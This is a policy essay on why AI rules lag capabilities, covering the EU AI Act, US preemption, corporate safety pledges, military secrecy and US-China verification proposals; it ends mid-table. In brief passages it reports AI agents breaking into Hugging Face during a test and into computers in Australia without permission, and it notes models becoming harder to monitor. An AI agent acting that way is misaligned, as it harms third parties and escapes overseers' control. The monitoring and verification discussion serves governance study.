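Rules for AI arrive late partly because legislators can't tell what a new technology will do until many people are using it. Companies also hold most of the evidence, regulators have few staff, and governments worry that strict rules will drive investment elsewhere. The result is governance lag, the time between a capability or risk appearing and an enforceable rule applying to it.

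These causes have different remedies. More staff would help a regulator that can't check the documents companies send it, but not a parliament that doesn't yet know which documents to ask for.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know which changes are needed. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

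Around 2011, Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote about a related difficulty called the pacing problem. Technology changes ever faster, while legislatures, agencies and courts work at their old speed or more slowly. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it wouldn't know what to write, and knowing that wouldn't remove the pacing problem.

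In their Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. A government that acts too soon may entrench policies that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responded by requiring companies to disclose evidence about risks now, so that later rules can draw on it, an approach Bommasani and colleagues had recommended as "evidence-generating policy". This is a sensible way to start, because a mistaken reporting duty does less damage than a mistaken ban. But disclosure requirements mostly produce evidence about risks that somebody has already thought to ask about.

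### How long is the lag?

The table follows the EU's AI Act from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021. The later dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on some practices, such as social scoring, apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
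| The Commission can fine the developers of those models | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys apply | August 2028 | 87 |

The Commission could first fine a model developer 63 months after the original proposal of April 2021. Negotiation took 39 of those months, and the other 24 gave companies and regulators time to prepare. Counting from the proposal exaggerates the lag for these models, because it had no duties for them until negotiators added some later. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 44 months.

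The last two dates in the table are later than the EU first planned. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for products by a year. According to Legal 500, the official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up national authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so companies can't count on another extension.

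Legislators can pass a narrower law faster. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, and a different law that mainly requires disclosure took effect 15 months later. A company can publish its own safety framework before a standards body finishes its work.

#### What can change in 18 months

In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. One way to measure how much AI could change in those roughly 18 months is by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times before the audits start, growing about 23-fold. Developers whose models could do eight-hour tasks in July 2026 would then have models that could do 180-hour tasks, more than four weeks of work for a person.

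This extrapolation depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubles every seven months instead of every four, the increase is only about sixfold, and nobody knows whether either rate will continue. The measure also relies largely on software tasks that are easy to score, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. A 23-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous.

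How quickly a law becomes outdated depends on what it requires, not just on how fast AI improves. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework no matter how capable its models are. A rule that named a particular hacking test would become outdated much faster, because new models might all pass the test.

### Regulators need evidence from the companies they regulate

A food inspector can buy a product in a shop and test it. An AI regulator can do something similar with a released model, but for most other facts it depends on the developer's reports or leaks. This makes good rules hard to write and enforce.

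The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office.

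The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer about its general-purpose models, and the AI Office can run its own tests on a model if the answers aren't enough. These powers give companies a reason to answer honestly, but the office must first suspect that an answer is wrong.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises this request and an open letter from three civil society groups. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. A developer that understated its compute might escape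 the strictest rules.

Regulators have some other sources of information. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent scientific experts, and tools for the public to complain and for employees to report breaches confidentially, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Outside experts can tell the office which questions to ask, but they usually don't know what happened inside a company, whereas an employee might.

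Sometimes rules also come late because the science they depend on is missing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, says in an Associated Press report carried by La Nación that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Earlier tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Requiring companies to disclose more test results won't help much if the tests are poor.

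### How many people check the models?

The table compares the main bodies that examine frontier models in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Body | Resources | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, of whom 35 to 40 work on the most powerful models | Can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Tests models that companies share voluntarily |
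| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, before new funding | Tests models that companies share voluntarily |

The EU's AI Act enforcement unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish news site Dagens PS, put the number at about 35 and said the work would probably need more than 150. By late September the unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). So the EU has the strongest powers but perhaps a quarter of the specialists it needs. Dagens PS blames slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with AI companies' salaries.

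CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs it as acting director. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, which prompted questions from Congress in August.

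In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear politics could influence the centre's findings, but others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. A House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

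In October, the British government announced an additional £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though the money could be spread over several years.

Companies like Google treat the cost of their models as confidential, so it is difficult to make a good comparison with developers' spending. But CAISSI's annual budget equals IBM's estimate of what its small Granite 3 8B model cost, and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement would fund the centre for 150 years. Checking a model costs much less than building one, so a regulator can work with a smaller budget than a developer's. However, it needs people who would recognise a misleading test result, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

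The careers of those who worked on *Trust but Verify* show how this happens. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, works at OpenAI. But Michael Chen moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, so governments can sometimes recruit these people too.

### Fear of losing to other places

A government that expects strict rules to send companies or investment abroad may wait for others to regulate first. If all governments reason this way, rules come late everywhere, even if each government would prefer to have them.

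Much of the argument in Washington since 2025 has been about whether states may regulate AI before Congress does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

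Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws has been a statute. These attempts may still have affected state laws. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits may have influenced Colorado's legislators, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

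Technology companies' main argument is about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These totals cover AI bills of all kinds, while Tam describes frontier AI safety laws in only four states (California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut).

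At a debate in December 2026, the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. He gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep. This is a good argument for making such laws consistent, but a weaker one against frontier safety laws, because few small businesses train models with 10^26 FLOP of compute.

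A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If task length doubled every four months, it would increase 512-fold in three years, though the earlier doubts about this measure apply even more strongly over a longer period.

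The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need.

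The country's governors have proposed a compromise. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. If Congress accepted this division but passed only weak rules, frontier developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

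According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, fears about competitiveness have slowed the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission hasn't decided whether to regulate more strictly when other countries may not follow. Officials also have to consider how the US government will react to fines on American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told journalists that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

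Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that good regulation helps innovation by building trust. She is also seeking an international agreement, which would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission for keeping enforcement below the level he would like.

Missing standards and unprepared authorities would have caused trouble for the EU even without competition, so competition probably explains less of the delay than critics suggest. Governments also copy one another's rules. California's law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. If these laws apply to any company that sells in the state, a developer can't escape them just by moving its office.

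### Voluntary promises in the meantime

Until a rule takes effect, outsiders depend largely on what companies have promised. Voluntary commitments partly solve the pacing problem because a company can make a promise in a week and update it as the technology changes. But the company can also weaken the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This resembles the leader in the race model, which can be careful only when it is far enough ahead. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when the public may need it most. In Anthropic's defence, a pause by one company might achieve little if a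 less careful rival took its place.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers found weaker or missing pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic. The seven reviewers graded nine companies' safety practices on 37 indicators for an index published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

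The grades depend heavily on the judgement of the reviewers, several of whom have long warned about advanced AI. Four companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may reflect missing information. Mistral complained that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

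The White House responded in September with another voluntary agreement with AI companies. It hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

### Does existing law already reach AI developers?

Some people doubt that there is much of a gap in the law, since AI companies must already obey laws on fraud, hacking, product safety and consumer protection. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. California also used existing powers to sue OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public. The EU used its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to open an investigation in January into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, according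 to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

So the lag is shorter than a list of AI laws would suggest. But general laws usually apply after a company has deceived or harmed somebody, and rarely require a developer to report a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose work Uuk summarises, finds a similar limit in the Digital Services Act, which applies to ChatGPT as a large search service but doesn't regulate how developers build or train models.

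Laws against deception can also discourage disclosure, because the FTC can check a detailed safety claim, and a company that publishes nothing is harder to accuse of lying. A duty to disclose would make silence less attractive. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict, though EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to do this.

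### When an early rule is wrong

Another objection is that waiting can be wise. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to argue that early choices shape a technology and its rules for a long time. They conclude that early policies should be designed carefully, but this is also a reason not to write too much into law before the evidence exists.

The AI Act, for example, generally exempts testing done before a model's release. That may have seemed harmless when the main worry was how customers would use AI. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the exemption left it unclear how far the Act applied. Changing the Act would require another round of negotiation, but the Omnibus shows that the EU can amend it quickly when it wants to.

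Thresholds can become outdated too. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, without taking on any of the Act's duties. The largest developers would probably stay above the threshold because they use better algorithms to build better models, so the law would mostly miss the developers behind them.

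Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials adjust thresholds over time and replace compute with another measure if necessary. States could also cover developers that a federal threshold missed, but the original FRONTIER Act would stop them from doing so through new rules on transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's version would let states cover those developers.

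## How open are states about their own AI, and can rivals check one another?

States generally reveal less about their own AI than they ask companies to reveal. The main AI laws exempt military and national-security uses, and a government can classify what it buys from a developer. Rival states can find each other's large data centres and estimate their computing power, but they have no tested way to check what the other trains there. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but by early December they had not publicly explained how the warnings would work.

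### National-security exemptions

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A defence ministry that buys a targeting system therefore has no duty under the Act to document it, register it or tell anyone it exists. The Act's introductory text gives two reasons for the exemption: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the laws of war are a better framework for weapons.

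The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the police borrow a surveillance system that a company built for the army, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The exemption covers AI systems but doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model to the public presumably keeps its duties for that model when it also supplies an army. But meeting those duties doesn't show outsiders what the army does with the model. Police, border and asylum authorities will have to register their high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU's database that the public can't see.

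The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. For other national-security activities, such as surveillance by intelligence agencies, each country may choose not to apply the treaty, on the understanding that it still obeys international law and respects its democratic institutions. That condition has some force because the European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints about secret surveillance, but the court can't examine a system that nobody suspects exists.

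US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, under a 2020 executive order and a later law. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish one, and other agencies can leave out sensitive entries. The public can therefore look up how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI in its hospitals, but not whether the air force uses it to choose targets. Congress's defence and intelligence committees can ask for classified briefings on such systems, though their members can't repeat what they hear.

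### When a company's model enters classified use

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Once a company's model runs on a classified network, outsiders lose most of their usual sources of information about it. Independent researchers can't test it there, customers can't complain in public, and employees with security clearances can go to prison for describing what they saw. Classified information is also exempt from the freedom-of-information requests that worried vendors selling AI to American cities.

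The classified model may also differ from the public one. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national-security customers and said they refuse less often when working with classified material. That may be sensible, because intelligence analysts have to read about subjects such as bombs, but a system card's results on refusals may not hold for the government's version.

The public learned something about the terms of these contracts in early 2026, because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over them. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The department replied that it didn't plan to do either, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It then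 declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published excerpts from it.

During the dispute Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that national-security agencies already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. This was more than the public had known before, but the list didn't include how often the model was wrong, who checked its answers, or whether it had contributed to anyone's death. Each side also chose what to reveal while trying to win an argument. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the department's terms, outsiders would probably never have heard that the two restrictions existed.

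### What the Chinese government learns from developers

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to assess the services' security and file their algorithms with the authorities. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes this as accountability through central monitoring, under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test a model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. Many of the risks the standard lists concern political content.

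The public sees much less of this than the regulator does. Local authorities announce which services have completed the filing. Headlines listed alongside Yicai's business news report *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) mention two new services in Beijing in July and two in Shanghai in September. Users can learn from these notices that a chatbot has passed, but not what the tests found.

The Chinese government therefore knows things about commercial models that the US government may have to request as a favour. It can also act on what it knows by keeping a service off the market, but no independent court or newspaper can easily check whether it acted well. The 2023 rules don't apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't require filings for a company's internal models or the army's systems, though the government may learn about those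 in other ways.

### Which secrets are justified?

Some military secrecy is easy to defend. An enemy that knew how an army's software recognises missile launchers would disguise its launchers, and if it knew that the software fails in fog, it would attack in fog. An intelligence agency may also hold information from an ally that would stop sharing if the agency published it. A company can withhold the details of a vulnerability until somebody repairs it, but a military weakness such as failure in fog may take years to fix.

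These reasons apply mostly to technical and operational details, and much less to the rules that soldiers must follow. The US Defense Department published its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it is hard to see how an enemy could exploit that. A government could also publish what it spends on military AI, who has to approve a new system, and how many serious failures it has investigated. An enemy might learn something from the number of failures, but a yearly total without details would give away little.

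A parliamentary committee or an inspector general can privately examine what a state keeps secret about its AI, if it has enough technical staff to understand the material. This review matters because the officials who decide what to classify are often the ones whom disclosure would embarrass.

Tran argues more broadly that rivalry changes how governments think about disclosure. When AI is useful for both business and war, officials start to treat a model's design, data and weights as a security weakness, even if the model has no military use. National security can then become a reason to protect ordinary commercial secrets too.

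### Why rivals find inspections hard to accept

Two rival states could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but such agreements are rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side needs enough inspection to catch the other cheating, but an inspector who can see that much may also learn where the weapons are, how well they work and how to destroy them.

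An agreement is possible only if the least inspection that would reliably detect cheating is no more than the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. If detection requires an inspection level of 60 on a scale of 100, but a state can safely allow only 40, no level will satisfy both sides, even if both want to comply. A better detection method might lower the required level to 30, and any level from 30 to 40 would then work. Negotiators can also raise the safe limit by hiding what inspectors don't need to see. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers concealed the warheads' design.

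Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but still obstructed inspectors, partly because their information could help the United States attack the regime. Many outsiders concluded from the obstruction that Iraq must be hiding weapons.

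AI seems harder to check than missiles in one way, because inspectors can't count models from outside a building and the same model can write advertisements and plan cyberattacks, so c is high. But it seems easier to check in another way, because the largest models need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and specialised chips that only a few companies make.

#### One data centre

Suppose the United States and China agreed to announce any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed on average, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It could reach the threshold in 29 days and perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

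An inspector could work out how much computing a data center has done by counting its chips and reading its electricity meter. But the same total could come from one forbidden training run, several permitted ones, or millions of people using a chatbot. The operator could show which it was by handing over its code, data and model weights, but it wants to keep those from rivals.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for rivals to check one another's training runs without exposing their models. During training, the chips regularly record a hash of the model's weights, a short string of digits that changes if the weights change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The operator must later provide a full record of the training run that accounts for these hashes. A computer that both sides trust reruns a few randomly chosen parts of the training and checks that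 they produce the right hashes. If that computer sits in a sealed room and reports only whether the record is genuine and how much compute it represents, the inspector learns almost nothing about the model.

A few random checks could be enough for a limit this high. A forbidden run would take up about 32% of the data centre's work over the 90 days. If inspectors checked what a chip was doing on ten randomly chosen occasions, they would miss the run about 2% of the time (0.68^10 ≈ 0.02). This assumes that the operator can't fake the records or avoid the checks.

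The method has several practical problems. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a rerun may not match perfectly, and a cheater could exploit the tolerance that inspectors allow. Both sides also have to trust the computer in the sealed room. And the method doesn't help with a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

### Verification proposals since 2025

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues try to address such weaknesses by combining six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. If each layer had an even chance of catching a cheater and the layers were independent, the cheater would escape all six less than 2% of the time. In practice, a state that can frighten its engineers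 into silence could defeat several of the human layers at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology hasn't been built or tested.

A related 2025 proposal by James Petrie and colleagues would put each chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. That processor could block an unannounced training job rather than only record it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and move all advanced chips, except those in small groups, to monitored sites. The data centre in the example would reach that limit in seven hours. A training run of this size is about 0.3% of the data centre's work over 90 days, so even 50 random checks would miss it 85% of the time. A low limit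 therefore requires nearly continuous monitoring, which states would find much harder to accept.

Tran suggests that when great powers can't credibly verify each other's AI, countries such as Singapore, South Korea and India could certify systems and translate between different sets of rules. Their auditors would look mainly at tests, records and procedures, much as drug regulators can approve a medicine without fully understanding how it works.

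| Proposal | What it could detect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the weights, with random reruns | False claims about a large training run | Trusted computers; a way to find undeclared chips |
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Large-scale training or deployment that breaks the rules | Tested devices; protection for people who report violations |
| Chips in sealed cases (Petrie and colleagues) | Forbidden jobs, before they run | Working hardware; a solution for chips already sold |
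| Monitored sites for nearly all advanced chips | Much smaller training runs | A reliable count of existing chips; political support |
| Certification by middle powers (Tran) | Missing tests or poor procedures | Access to military systems; acceptance by both great powers |

Trust in the hardware may be the hardest of these problems. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. A government that suspects backdoors in an ordinary American chip won't readily accept one designed to monitor it, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

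Even perfect monitoring of training compute would miss dangers that take little compute, such as a state stealing another country's weights or adapting an open-weight model for cyberattacks. There is also no treaty yet for the proposals to verify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

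### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started with something much easier, agreeing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The talks may have that value, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that same prospect gives China a reason to say little.

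The first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November" and the Chinese government wrote "in November".

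#### What would go through the channel?

Neither announcement defined "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. OpenAI's agents have already done this in Australia. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

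A warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if the other side believed it. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would show that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. The United States could send China the agent's logs, but the logs might reveal how the agent broke in and what else it can do. Triolo also thinks that whether the channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

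Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and OpenAI took weeks to notice the Australian intrusion. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California has such a rule, but the reports go to the state government. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest models to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

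*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account 玉渊谭天, suggested an agenda for the November talks. It proposed that the two sides agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information to report them, and what should happen if one side doesn't. The last item will be difficult because neither country is likely to let the other punish it. The article also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could build trust with China first if Washington moves slowly.

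#### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The narrower wording might not cover a single drone strike, which might count as a military decision but not as a major operation.

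The agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an officer is involved in the decision whether they approve a machine's recommendation after two seconds or study it for an hour. Only the military's own records could show which happened, and no army wants to show those to its rival. The promise could still be useful if each government puts it into its own orders.

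The US and Chinese militaries talk to each other. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another, on unsafe encounters at sea, met in Shanghai later that month. Progress on an agreement to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. These groups could handle an AI incident involving ships or aircraft, but other officials would probably handle a runaway commercial agent.

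It is unclear whether the promised exchange on AI took place. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (udn) gave its date as 27 November. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session had happened or been postponed. The White House could argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen met its deadline, but the report of a separate session a week later suggests that officials had planned something more. According to udn, the two sides had agreed only on the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again before then.

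## What can be known about systems built by non-state groups?

Outsiders can learn almost everything about the models some public research consortia build, but hardly anything about a model that a criminal gang adapts for its own use. Disclosure rules are designed for developers with a name, an address and a product to release. When a group has none of these, outsiders can usually best estimate its abilities from the strongest model it could have downloaded.

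### Four kinds of builder

| Builder | How it usually gets a model | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public research consortium | Trains one on public computers | Often the weights, data and code |
| Open-source collective | Trains a small model or adapts a larger one | Whatever the volunteers publish, often a lot |
| Company below the legal thresholds | Trains or adapts one to sell or use | What its customers ask for |
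| Criminal or armed group | Downloads one, or misuses a company's service | Traces that victims, police and AI companies find |

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the Firefox developer that campaigns for open technology, describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. It also describes a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Withholding those recordings protects the people who supplied them rather than a commercial secret.

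Outsiders have a harder time learning about systems built by small companies. The strictest disclosure laws apply only above certain levels of compute or revenue, and a company that adapts a downloaded model for its own staff releases nothing that researchers could test. But such a company normally appears in a business register, so legislators could require it to report.

Regulators cannot enforce a legal duty against a gang they cannot identify. A gang also doesn't need to do a large training run. It can download a finished model, remove the safeguards, and run the model on its own computers or on ones rented under a false name. There is no public evidence that any armed group has trained a large model of its own.

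### How criminal use comes to light

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded money from them. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking individual or small group that had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. Amazon thought the motive was money and found no link to a government.

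Anthropic could investigate because the criminal used a model on Anthropic's own servers. Amazon learned a lot because the attackers had left their plans and tools on a publicly accessible server. A more careful criminal running a downloaded model would have left neither kind of evidence, so published cases probably understate the use of open-weight models.

Even experts who have the software may not know who made it. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack code. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

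State-backed hackers belong in a separate category because they have a government's money and protection. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that sent requests to an Alibaba model through Hugging Face, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. State and non-state groups can be hard to tell apart, since some governments tolerate or hire criminals.

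### How compute thresholds age

A group that trains its own model may fall outside the law if it uses little enough compute. As the FRONTIER Act example showed, better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, which can bring it below a fixed threshold. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a 10^26 FLOP model at three rates of algorithmic improvement.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
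|---|---|---|---|
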